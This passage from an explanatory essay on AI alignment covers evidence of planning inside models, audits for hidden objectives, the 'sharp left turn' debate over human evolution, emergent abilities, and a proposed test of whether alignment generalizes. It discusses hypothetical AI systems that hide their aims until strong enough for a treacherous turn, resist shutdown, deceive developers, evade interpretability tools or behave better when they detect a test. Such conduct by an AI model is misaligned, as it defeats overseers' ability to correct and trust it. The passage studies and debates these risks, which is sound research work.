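Hanna and Ameisen also found internal features that represent the planned word. Switching these off made models less likely to choose "an" correctly, and multiplying them by five often corrected a model that had wrongly chosen "a". This worked even in some models that usually failed, so those models seemed to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

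Rhyming requires a model to plan further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen describe a 2025 study in which researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a carrot that ended in "grab it". Changing the model's internal feature for "rabbit" changed both the rhyme and the words before it. But in Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found that the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom used it to shape the rest of the line.

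Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where language models store information about the upcoming rhyme in a couplet. In the larger models they tested, probes could recover this information at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. To test whether the models used it, Ma and Rui replaced the internal signals at the line break with signals from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B then produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, though this estimate is rough because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. The other models, including one with 70 billion weights, were almost unaffected and kept relying on the last word of the first line.

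This result is a reason for caution about probes in general, because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use at that point. It also shows that planning doesn't depend on size alone. Yet *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. The findings may be compatible, because a model could produce words that lead up to a rhyme while still getting the rhyme sound from the first line.

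None of these experiments shows a language model comparing possible lines by some criterion. A model that has settled on "rabbit" has a target, but it may have reached it by association. The experiments support the claim that some language models plan, which is weaker than the claim that they contain a mesa-optimizer.

### Scoring an earlier set of predictions

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from an alignment training program's winter 2022 cohort, had anticipated what researchers would find when it argued that networks such as transformers would rely on a messy collection of heuristics rather than repeat one clean procedure. Like *Searching for Search*, it pointed out that a transformer would have to learn such a procedure separately for each layer, which wastes space. The post compares such a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on habits from years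 of careful search.

The paper lists predictions that could turn out to be false and says its argument would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence.

| Prediction | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on problems that optimizers usually solve won't repeat one procedure | Transformers with three or seven attention layers perform like three or seven steps of one algorithm (von Oswald and colleagues) | Counts against it, on artificial data |
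| This also holds for networks that solve mazes | The Sokoban network extends its plans by applying the same kernels repeatedly, but it is recurrent (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Doesn't count, because of the exemption |
| This also holds for networks trained to play chess | A chess network looks a few steps ahead | Unclear, since heuristics could include some look-ahead |
| Networks won't rediscover the standard algorithms for the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit a weight limit) | One of the authors intended to test this | Open |
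| General-purpose language models use different circuits for chess and Go | The rhyming and "a" or "an" experiments don't test this | Open |
| Larger models do more internal optimization, and the increase is gradual | Planning improves with size in Qwen-3 (Hanna and Ameisen), but only one model used the rhyme stored at the line break (Ma and Rui) | Some support, if planning counts |

The strongest evidence against the post comes from work on fitting rules to sequences, which worries people much less than planning does. A reader commenting on the post pointed to earlier papers suggesting that transformers might be doing gradient descent. One of the post's authors replied that the evidence didn't seem very conclusive, and a commenter answered that the papers already showed something close to gradient descent.

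Without the exemption for recurrent networks, the prediction would have clearly failed on the Sokoban result. But the post stated the exemption in advance, so it wasn't added to fit the result. It also follows from the post's argument, since a recurrent network can reuse the same layer. The exemption may matter more now that many language models write out long chains of reasoning. A model that reads its own earlier steps can repeat a procedure many times, even with a fixed number of layers. The post acknowledged that written reasoning could make fairly complicated planning possible.

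### Reading the goal of a larger model

We can know that a network plans without knowing its objective. To test whether an audit can uncover a model's objective, researchers can train a model to have a hidden one and then audit it, as Samuel Marks and colleagues did in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025).

In an audit of this kind, the researchers already know the model's goal, so they can check whether the auditors are right. They usually can't do this with an ordinary model. But a goal trained into a model on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. And if the auditors worked out the goal from the model's behavior or training data, they would not have shown that the model searches for ways to achieve it.

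Nobody can yet say whether the most capable models are optimizers under the 2019 definition. Taufeeque and colleagues write that modern AI agents appear to reason, but that whether they internally optimize a goal is unresolved. Their Sokoban network has 1.28 million weights, and they could inspect each of its 96 channels by hand. The largest model in which Hanna and Ameisen traced planning circuits has more than 10,000 times as many weights. Their method requires training additional networks to translate the model's signals into readable features, which Ma and Rui describe as effectively a second training run.

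Size is one obstacle, and not knowing what to look for is another. The Sokoban researchers knew that a plan would consist of moves on a grid, and those who studied couplets knew that it would involve a rhyme. Nobody has a list of the possible plans for an agent that spends hours writing software. Researchers could look for a goal that worries them, but they might miss one they hadn't thought of, or one that influences the model only in situations they didn't test. So if they found no optimizer in a frontier model with these methods, it could still contain one.

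## Is human evolution evidence for a sharp left turn?

People who expect a sharp left turn have to rely on indirect evidence, and much of it comes from human evolution. The argument in Soares's essay has four premises:

1. Natural selection produced a learner that works much faster than selection does, the human brain.
2. Human abilities then took off. People reached the moon without generations of selection for better rocket engineers.
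3. Human goals were not the goal of selection, and they did not become so once people understood genetic fitness.
4. AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that caused the take-off and the mismatch in goals.

The conclusion is that an AI's abilities will probably increase sharply too, and that its good conduct won't keep up. Most of the dispute is about the last premise, the only one that mentions AI.

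Soares had used the human take-off to answer people who doubted that one AI could run away with the future. They argued that larger organizations would already have slightly weaker systems. Soares replied that humans with machines sharply outperform other animals on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. The comparison is evidence that humans pulled ahead, but it doesn't explain why. Some people objected that humans may have pulled ahead simply because they invented culture, and that nothing inside an existing culture could do the same. Soares reported this objection but declined to argue further, saying only that people who don't believe in a hard problem won't tackle it.

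### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope worked out the objection about culture in detail in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). An animal learns throughout its life, but its offspring inherit only its genes, so almost everything it learned disappears when it dies. Humans got around this by passing on part of what they had learned.

Pope estimated how much difference this made. A brain that makes two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in their culture, culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. These inputs are guesses, and Pope counts a brain update as equal to a round of selection, though he thinks an update is probably worth more. Even if the result were 1,000 times too high, culture would still advance 100 times faster.

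On this account, brains had been improving steadily for a long time, but this made little difference until people could build on what earlier generations had learned. The take-off therefore doesn't show that learners suddenly become much more capable once they pass some threshold of intelligence.

Pope sees no comparable waste in AI development. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than training millions of small ones and deleting each after it has learned something. He doubts that OpenAI used as much computing to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but each one uses so much more computing than the last that recovering the earlier effort would speed up progress far less than culture did for humans.

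To repeat the human case, Pope says, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose training signal ignores human values, give it about a billion times more optimization than the process that built it, and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to a carmaker that uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can't learn anything about their own fire risk from its exploding cars, because they know the landmines cause the explosions and they don't use them. He argues that if we similarly know what caused the human take-off, and AI development lacks that cause, forecasters shouldn't refer to evolution even as an illustration.

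Pope still thinks AI could advance very fast if AI systems start doing much of the AI research or collecting their own training data. He expects a smaller jump than the one culture produced, and says that people can experiment on early versions of both processes.

Pope has a separate argument about goals. Soares's example suggests that evolution trained humans in one environment and they then behaved differently in another, like the agent that learned to find red doors. But a modern person's brain has been learning from modern rewards since birth, so Pope regards ancient and modern humans as two training runs of the same system. Comparing them doesn't show how a single trained system will behave when its situation changes.

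The essay won one of two $50,000 first prizes in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of alignment research, for arguments that might change its views on AI risk. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. They sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected.

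### Do we know why human abilities took off?

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied that Pope's history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Many animals pass on more than genes. Their young imitate them, for instance, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys have neurons that fire both when they perform an action and when they watch another animal perform it, which suggests that their brains devote a lot of capacity to imitation. Kulveit finds it suspicious that animals evolved so many ways around the bottleneck and yet such a large gain was still available.

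He suggests that culture may have been a new search process that ran on many brains at once and discovered fire, language and trade. He imagines a world where repeating one particular string of 128 bits gives an ancestor a magical advantage. Our ancestors could have had plenty of capacity to pass on the string without having the string. Progress in such a world would be much more prone to sudden jumps. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025), summarizing his reply, says there is no consensus on which human innovation was the crucial one.

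A commenter defended Pope, pointing out that the other channels are far weaker than speech. A beaver may inherit a dam, but beavers don't seem to improve on their parents' designs. Most of Pope's argument would survive if he said that animals fail to accumulate improvements, instead of saying that they lose everything. Kulveit's reply is a stronger objection to Pope's confidence, because Pope's rule about ignoring evolution applies only if we know what caused the take-off, and we have several plausible explanations.

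Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, objected to Pope's rule itself. He asked readers to imagine that human abilities had grown gradually over millions of years and that people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. He argued that this history would surely have made a sharp left turn seem less likely, so the real history must make it seem more likely. He also thought the rule would exclude most arguments from past cases, since the causes never match exactly.

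Pope and Mowshowitz are both partly right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that general learners tend to take off regardless of what process produced them. If Pope's explanation is correct, the human take-off was certain whether or not this tendency exists. If his explanation is wrong, the take-off had a 90% chance if the tendency exists and a 30% chance if it doesn't.

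| Confidence in Pope's explanation | Probability of a general tendency, given the human take-off |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 80% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% |

Only someone who is certain of Pope's explanation should dismiss evolution entirely as evidence of a general tendency, but someone who is fairly confident in it should give evolution very little weight.

Mowshowitz also didn't find the argument about goals reassuring. If modern humans turned out differently because they are the product of a fresh training run, he argued, then a system's goals depend heavily on the details of its training, and developers change those details with every model.

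### Byrnes's replacement for evolution

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach us much. He compares the human genome to the code that developers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run. Evolution then corresponds, at most, to an automated search over a few settings in the code.

In his alternative story, a demigod named Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to be good at passing on their genes. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and some sensible drives, such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. She tests the design in Africa and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, birth control and drugs that suppress the hunger she designed, and hardly anyone will pay to become a sperm donor. Ev had never made people care about their genes as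 such, and this mattered much more after they had transformed their surroundings.

The story avoids Pope's objection about the two training runs, because Ev resembles a programmer who writes the learning algorithm and reward. Other writers, including Katja Grace, have argued that humans haven't really abandoned evolution's goal, since most people still want children and our descendants may settle other planets. Byrnes replies that we can't say whether Ev would be pleased, because she is fictional and the story doesn't specify exactly what she wanted. He claims only that she would be surprised, which is weaker than claiming that an AI's alignment will fail. Still, a surprise from a very capable AI could be dangerous.

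Byrnes thinks Pope explained only one of the things people need to make progress. They have to produce and share ideas, but also judge which ones make sense and keep building on the good ones. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody has given them new data. Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" only for the point when AI systems can learn in this open-ended way without people. His definition doesn't require the change to be sudden, and he would bet on something more gradual than a single training run.

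He said that the models available to the public when he wrote could not do this to any significant degree, because they could build on a new idea only within one conversation or when developers trained them again. He concluded that the turn had not yet happened, but left open whether models released the following year could do this. Kulveit had made a similar point in 2023, when a user could explain something new to GPT-4 but the model would no longer know it in a new chat.

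Developers keep what a model learns in training, but the model may lose what it works out in use, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. This loss would resemble the bottleneck that Pope said AI development lacked. If models do lose this learning, Pope's own explanation of the human take-off gives some reason to expect faster progress once they can keep it and build on it. How much faster depends on how much useful learning they lose now, which none of these writers measured.

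### Could alignment generalize further than abilities?

Pope and Beren Millidge make the opposite prediction to Soares. In Byrnes's summary, they argue that people usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. For example, someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still be firmly against making one. An AI that learns such preferences could therefore apply them to things that neither it nor its developers can yet do, and ask a person when it is unsure.

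Pope also points to experience with existing systems. He lists eight alignment techniques, including RLHF, and eleven advances in capabilities, such as more efficient ways to train large models. He expects some problems when developers combine them, but he doesn't expect any of the advances to make a technique useless. Interpretability is his main exception, because a method for reading one type of network may not work on another. Most of the eleven advances are modest, so his comparison is better evidence about ordinary progress than about a sudden jump.

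Byrnes traces the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. If people check each new idea an AI develops, they can give feedback before the AI acts on it. If the AI works alone for a long time, it may come across options its training never covered, and these may lead it to stop wanting to be helpful. Byrnes leans towards pessimism but says one version of this problem is neither hopeless nor fine by default.

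A commenter on his review replied that developers give language models far more guidance than evolution gave humans. The models learn from court rulings, philosophy books and millions of personal stories, whereas people started with a few crude drives. This is a good reason to doubt that the mismatch in goals will be as large for AI, but a weaker reason to think that a model will act on what it has learned about human values, since it can understand a preference without sharing it.

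### The analogy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares used evolution again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". The analogy there mainly supports the premise about goals. Evolution selected for reproduction but produced humans who enjoy ice cream and use condoms, so they argue that developers shouldn't expect to get the goals they train for either.

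The book's online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, grants that AI training lacks the conditions that produced human love and friendship. AI systems imitate text and solve artificial problems, and they don't have to find mates and allies in a hunter-gatherer band. This is consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that goals depend on the details of training. But if the details matter this much, the human case is a poor guide to how far an AI's goals will differ from its developers' intentions.

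Pope had already answered the ice cream example in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Our ancestors had no ice cream, so evolution could not select against a taste for it, whereas developers can penalize a model for behavior they don't want. Penalties work for behavior that developers can foresee or observe, but Soares worries about options that nobody considered during training.

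*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. A breeder has a purpose, watches the results and can decide not to breed from a vicious dog. This comparison fits supervised training better, but we can learn little from it about how an animal would behave if it became much more capable than its breeder.

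The analogy depends heavily on what people compare. Byrnes likens gradient descent to learning within a lifetime. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, compares it to evolution instead, because under certain assumptions the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness. That mathematical similarity is real, but it concerns how the two processes make changes and doesn't imply that their products will suddenly become much more capable or have the wrong goals.

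A character in the fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy* defends using evolution because it is our only example of an outer optimization process producing general intelligence. This is a good reason to study it, but a single example makes it harder to tell which of its features were essential.

### The argument without evolution

The idea of a sharp left turn doesn't depend entirely on the analogy with human evolution. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a roundup of responses to the book, Byrnes agrees with about 90% of the book but disputes some of its reasoning. He thinks more than one line of argument leads to the book's conclusions.

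Soares gives one such argument himself. Many different tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately, just as counting apples and counting sheep both teach arithmetic. He compares good thinking to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. But a system can think accurately while pursuing almost any goal, and he sees nothing similar that would draw its goals towards ours. Yudkowsky's version, which Byrnes quotes, is that "reality hits back" at wrong predictions, but not at a goal that fits all the training examples and is wrong elsewhere.

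*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes a related argument from machine learning. Training favors simple solutions, which helps a network that acts intelligently in training to act intelligently elsewhere. The essay claims that this preference for simplicity helps much less with acting in line with human values, even when the network understands what its supervisors want.

Pope's account of culture doesn't affect these arguments, because they don't rely on human history. People who accept Millidge's view would instead reply that a model can learn a general preference for what people want as readily as it learns a general skill. Experiments on how trained models behave could provide evidence about that disagreement.

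Without evolution, the concept loses most of the support for the word "sharp". A difference in how well abilities and goals generalize could appear gradually, and developers might notice and correct it. Soares's well analogy gives some reason to expect abilities to improve together, but no indication of how quickly. The human take-off seemed to be evidence that the change would be fast, and Pope's objection weakens that part of the evolution analogy most.

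## Attempts to turn the sharp left turn into a testable prediction

Experiments can help with that disagreement only if people agree on what the sharp left turn predicts, and at first they didn't even agree on what the phrase meant. In December 2022, about six months after Soares introduced it, a reader on LessWrong complained that it had come into wide use without a crisp definition. The reader listed five things it might include:

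1. An AI's capabilities generalize further than its values.
2. This happens, or starts to matter, when the AI reaches a certain level of power.
3. The capabilities increase very fast.
4. The AI makes a "treacherous turn", meaning that it behaves well until it is strong enough to pursue its own aims openly.
5. The change from apparent good behavior to treachery is also very fast.

The reader thought that the essay defined only the difference in how capabilities and values generalize, and that people had picked up the rest as connotations. What counts as a sharp left turn depends on which connotations someone includes. Suppose models get better at unfamiliar work over ten years while their conduct in unfamiliar situations slowly gets worse. Their capabilities would have generalized further than their values, but not suddenly. An AI that had hidden its real aims all along could make a treacherous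 turn without its values failing to generalize, because it would only have stopped pretending.

At least one researcher used "sharp left turn" to mean something else again. He studied how neural networks improve as developers make them larger or give them more data, and he used the phrase for a switch from slow to faster improvement. He thought his formula might predict such switches, which would be a testable claim but not one about alignment.

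Soares had clarified that the sharp left turn didn't require an AI to redesign itself to become more intelligent, although he thought it could happen that way. He pointed out that humans outstrip other animals even though they can't redesign their own minds.

### Dividing the prediction into claims

In August 2022, researchers at the AI company DeepMind published what they described as a work-in-progress breakdown of the sharp left turn. It consists of three main claims and two optional ones that would make the danger greater. The researchers didn't say how to measure any of these claims, but each suggests a measurement.

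| Claim | A possible measurement | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities generalize far, to many fields the AI was not trained for | Scores on tasks from fields that developers left out of training | New models still need separate training for each field |
| Optional: they generalize in all these fields at the same time | Whether gains in unrelated fields coincide across successive models | Different fields improve at different times |
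| Optional: they generalize abruptly | Scores at closely spaced points in training, under several scoring rules | Scores rise gradually under every reasonable rule |
| Alignment techniques that worked before stop working during this change | Whether a technique still affects conduct in the unfamiliar fields | Its effect persists as capabilities spread |
| People can't intervene | The time between the first sign of trouble, someone noticing it and a successful fix | Developers repeatedly notice and fix problems in time |

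Splitting the prediction into three claims makes it harder to mistake evidence for one of them for evidence for all three. An AI that is good at many things is, by itself, what developers are trying to build. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to capabilities generalizing far, a 50% chance to alignment techniques failing if that happens, and a 50% chance to people being unable to intervene if both happen. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20%. If it became certain from a new model that capabilities generalize far, the total would rise only to 25%.

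The DeepMind researchers also suggested ways the turn could happen. An AI might start to learn outside its training, for instance by writing notes to itself, much as people pass on knowledge without changing their genes. Alignment techniques might work on a model with few notes but fail once it has many. Researchers could test this by giving copies of one model different amounts of notes and comparing how the copies behave.

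An abrupt change might come from what the researchers called a capability overhang, in which a model's skills improve steadily but all remain limited by one missing ability, such as an understanding of its own situation. Once the model acquired that ability, it could suddenly use its other skills much more effectively. This account predicts that many skills will improve together, so evidence that they don't would count against it. The researchers left how alignment techniques might fail for a later post, even though that failure is what would make the turn dangerous.

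One of them later wrote that they still endorsed the breakdown, and that writing it had helped them understand the idea better, or at all. But they now saw the sharp left turn as a special case of a more widely accepted account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. That account requires capabilities to generalize far and people to fail to intervene, but it doesn't require an abrupt change or gains in every field at once. It also needs only a weak version of the claim about alignment techniques, such as that interpretability tools fail to detect deceptive reasoning. Gradual progress would therefore be evidence against a sharp left turn, but not much evidence against the broader account. A model that deceived its developers would support the broader account without confirming a sharp left turn.

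### What Soares would count as evidence

Soares illustrated his prediction with a fictional company called OpenMind. Its staff train AI systems in video games to pursue goals described in English. They also train the systems to let certain characters remove them from a game, to avoid strip-mining in *Minecraft*, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. When the sharp left turn comes, the systems' ability to reason accurately carries over to new situations, but their willingness to be shut down does not.

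He therefore expects good results before the turn, which is why he wrote in his footnote on falsifiability that correct answers to moral questions would be little evidence either way. Chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he wrote in another footnote that he saw no reason to think a more intelligent chimpanzee would be more likely than a more intelligent squirrel to give up its hunger and eat only for the sake of its genes. He predicted that models would do better on various measures of alignment and that this would give people a false sense of security.

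A theory can reasonably predict reassuring early results, but then those results can't do much to test it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the sharp left turn hypothesis is true. They expect a current model to behave well with probability 0.90 if it is true and 0.95 if it is false. The model behaves well. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(true | good behavior) = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.486.

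One well-behaved model lowers their probability for the hypothesis only from 50% to 48.6%. Ten such results would lower it to about 37% if they were independent, but successive models share data and training methods, so the real effect would be smaller. With the same numbers, one badly behaved model would raise it from 50% to 67%, because bad behavior is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true. Someone who treats good behavior as uninformative can't also treat bad behavior as strong confirmation unless they assign probabilities like these, and they should state them.

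Soares named one observation that would obviously change his mind, a full superintelligence that had not taken the turn, but he noted that it would come too late to be useful. He did not specify what lower thresholds might also change his mind.

Optimists have tried to strengthen the evidence from good behavior by looking for earlier signs of bad behavior. *Alignment will happen by default* considers the objection that AI systems behave well only because they can't yet take over. It replies that they also can't hide a plot in their written reasoning unless developers train them to, and that nobody has seen them plotting a takeover. It then asks why such thoughts would suddenly appear later.

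This is good evidence against a treacherous turn by current models, because a model with hidden aims should sometimes reveal them in its reasoning. It is much weaker evidence against the turn Soares describes, because the systems in his example acquire a secret wish to avoid being shut down only when they become better at reasoning.

In another online discussion, an optimist argued that future models would probably improve gradually, and that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, techniques that work on one have a good chance of working on the next. A critic, who admitted to being uncharitable, rephrased this as the claim that there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet. The optimist's argument is better than that, but it depends on capabilities improving gradually.

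### Can abrupt changes be predicted?

People had two reasons to think that a dangerous ability might appear without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and added that such abilities could not have been predicted by directly extrapolating from the smaller models. Researchers had also found seven tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, on which accuracy rose sharply at a certain model size.

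A 2022 Alignment Forum post suggested that researchers might be able to predict such changes. On those seven tasks, the probability that models assigned to the correct answer had increased smoothly with size, even while accuracy remained low. The post proposed tracking dangerous behavior the same way. For example, researchers could write hundreds of multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and measure the probability that successive models assign to the worrying answers. If it kept rising, they would have a warning before any model chose those answers.

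A commenter objected that the post gave no threshold at which the jump would come, so the smooth curve couldn't be used to predict its timing. The post's author clarified that the method might predict whether a behavior would appear, but not exactly when. The commenter replied that even this wasn't established, because the post had shown smooth curves only for tasks on which accuracy eventually jumped. If the curves for tasks with no jump looked the same, a rising curve couldn't be used to predict whether a jump would come.

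Another commenter pointed out that, in one set of results, the probabilities models gave to correct and incorrect answers both rose with model size until the two diverged. A rising probability for a worrying answer might therefore mean only that models were getting better at producing plausible answers of any kind. Researchers would need to compare that probability with the probability of an equally plausible harmless answer.

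A defender of the proposal thought that people could predict many jumps if they considered how each task was scored. He suggested testing this by showing forecasters only the small models' results and asking them to predict the large models' results. He expected the forecasters to succeed. Another reader doubted that any of this was about the concept in Soares's essay.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring rules created most of the apparent jumps. Their explanation starts with the probability *p* that a model gets one token right, a token being a word, part of a word or a digit. They assume that *p* rises smoothly with the number of weights, *N*, for example as

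*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α),

where *c* is a positive constant and α is a negative one. If an answer has *L* tokens and scores a point only when all of them are right, accuracy is roughly *p*^*L*. If the score instead depends on how many tokens are wrong, the expected number of errors is roughly *L*(1 − *p*). For an answer with ten tokens, the two scores give very different impressions of the same models.

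| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 98% | 82% | 0.2 |

Someone who saw only the middle column could think the last two models had gained an ability the first two lacked. The calculation treats each token as independent of the others. Schaeffer and his co-authors admit this isn't true, but they thought the calculation matched the published jumps well enough.

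"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether strict scoring rules make gradual improvement look sudden. OpenAI's GPT-3 models seemed to learn multiplication and addition abruptly as they got larger, but the same outputs showed smooth improvement when scored by the number of wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer. Under the strict rule, a much larger set of test questions showed that even the smaller models sometimes got an answer right. On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. The paper also showed that a strict enough rule could make image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

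This is strong evidence that many reported jumps came from the scoring. It offers only limited reassurance about safety, because some real outcomes are also all-or-nothing. A cyberattack with ten necessary steps fails if any step fails, so an AI's success rate could rise very quickly while its skill at each step improved slowly. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point, that the measure people care about may itself be discontinuous.

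### What researchers found after 2023

Later experiments suggest that scoring doesn't explain every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared them by loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rather than by size. On eight of their twelve sets of test questions, models improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. On the two sets of exam questions, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer. Past the threshold, however, performance climbed gradually rather than jumping.

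Snell and colleagues tried to predict where such a bend would come. They found that training weak models directly on a task made them start to improve at it earlier, and that more of this training made the improvement start even earlier. They fitted a curve to this pattern and extended it back to models that see only a few examples in their prompt. In the best cases, they correctly predicted the point of improvement using only models trained with a quarter of the computing power needed to reach it.

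Their method provides the threshold missing from the 2022 proposal for at least some tasks, but it would be hard to use for alignment. Each of their main tests had correct answers that existing large models could already give, so the researchers could check their predictions. Researchers could train a weak model on examples of deception, but this might only show how easily the model learns to deceive, not when a larger one would start to do so by itself.

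The accuracy of a forecast also depends on the measure it extrapolates from. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that a model's size poorly predicted when it would gain an emergent ability, probably because developers' models differ in data and design. Training compute was a better predictor.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a reason why both sides could be partly right. They trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. They then tested the networks on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the share of successful networks grew gradually,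 but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained distinct when the researchers used a continuous score.

They saw the same thing in language models. They took a model with half a billion weights, randomly reset its last layers 80 times and trained each version further on a mixture containing 10% exam questions. Some versions scored close to zero because they couldn't produce a valid answer, while others matched or beat random guessing. When they repeated this with a model three times as large, every version scored about as well as guessing or better. Developers usually train only one model of each size, so a leap they see from one size to the next might depend partly on luck.

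In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the cause of sudden jumps in ability. They studied copies saved during the training of models with 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The ability appeared abruptly, at a different time for each seed, and earlier on average in larger models. It appeared when the model's attention layers learned which earlier tokens to use. The researchers then copied these attention patterns into the last saved version that couldn't yet do the task, which recovered most of the missing performance. This is good evidence that something inside the models had changed suddenly, and that the jump was not just a result of scoring.

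A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion, that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. So some evidence supports abrupt changes in particular skills. But copying a sequence or adding longer numbers is far narrower than mastering physics and bioengineering. None of these experiments found that many unrelated skills improved together, and a large model's average performance can improve smoothly even if it learns each skill suddenly. The experiments also didn't measure alignment, so they can't show whether good conduct lags behind when an ability appears.

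### A test on the same unfamiliar tasks

To test for a sharp left turn, researchers would need to score capability and alignment on the same unfamiliar tasks, across several generations of models. The CoinRun agents failed a simple version of this test, because they kept avoiding obstacles but ignored the coin. But those experiments compared one kind of agent in two settings, whereas the sharp left turn is a prediction about what happens as systems become more capable.

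Researchers could start with a set of familiar tasks, similar to those in the model's training, and a set of unfamiliar tasks from fields the developer had left out. Each task would include an instruction that the model could break to finish more easily, such as to stay out of a certain account or to report every step. The capability score would be the share of tasks the model completed, and the alignment score would be the share on which it followed the instruction.

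A weak model might obey an instruction not to take a shortcut only because it couldn't work out how to take it. To rule this out, researchers could first tell the model to take the shortcut in a separate run, then score alignment only on the tasks where it succeeded. They would also need to make the tasks look like ordinary work, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

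Suppose that an older model completes 60% of familiar tasks and 18% of unfamiliar ones, so 30% of its capability carries over. It follows the instructions on 90% of familiar tasks and 81% of unfamiliar ones, so 90% of its alignment carries over. A newer model completes 90% of familiar tasks and 72% of unfamiliar ones, so 80% of its capability carries over, and it follows the instructions on 95% of familiar tasks. If it follows them on only 57% of unfamiliar tasks, the carry-over for alignment has dropped to 60%, as a believer in the sharp left turn would expect. If it follows them on 90% of unfamiliar tasks, the carry-over has risen to about 95%, which counts against that view.

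| Capability on unfamiliar tasks | Alignment on unfamiliar tasks | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rises suddenly | Falls suddenly at the same point | Strong support for a sharp left turn |
| Rises gradually | Falls gradually | Capabilities generalize further than alignment, but not sharply |
| Rises a lot | Stays the same or improves | Evidence against, up to the level of capability tested |
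| Stays low | Any result | No test, because capabilities haven't spread |
| Rises | Falls, but equally on familiar tasks | The alignment training got worse overall, so this isn't a failure to generalize |

Both sides would have to state their probability for each outcome before seeing any results. They would also have to agree on how much capability must carry over for the result to count, perhaps 80%, so that nobody could later say the models weren't capable enough. This would put numbers on the thresholds Soares left unspecified. If believers in the sharp left turn gave a 30% chance to alignment holding up and sceptics gave it 80%, then seeing it hold up would lower an undecided person's belief in the sharp left turn from 50% to 27%, a much larger change than in the earlier example.

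The test is useful only if a sharp left turn would happen at a level of capability that people can safely study. A LessWrong post described three possibilities. If turns happen in weak models, researchers can watch alignment fail many times and learn from it. If they happen only in models far more capable than people, aligned models may help solve the problem first. According to the post, a turn near human level would be the most dangerous, because researchers would have neither the practice nor the help. In that case, the first model to fail the test might already be dangerous. The post suggested putting weak models in environments that encourage alignment failures, so that researchers could study turns sooner. But a provoked failure shows only that a turn is possible, and gives little indication of how likely one is in ordinary training.

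### Capability and alignment in recent models

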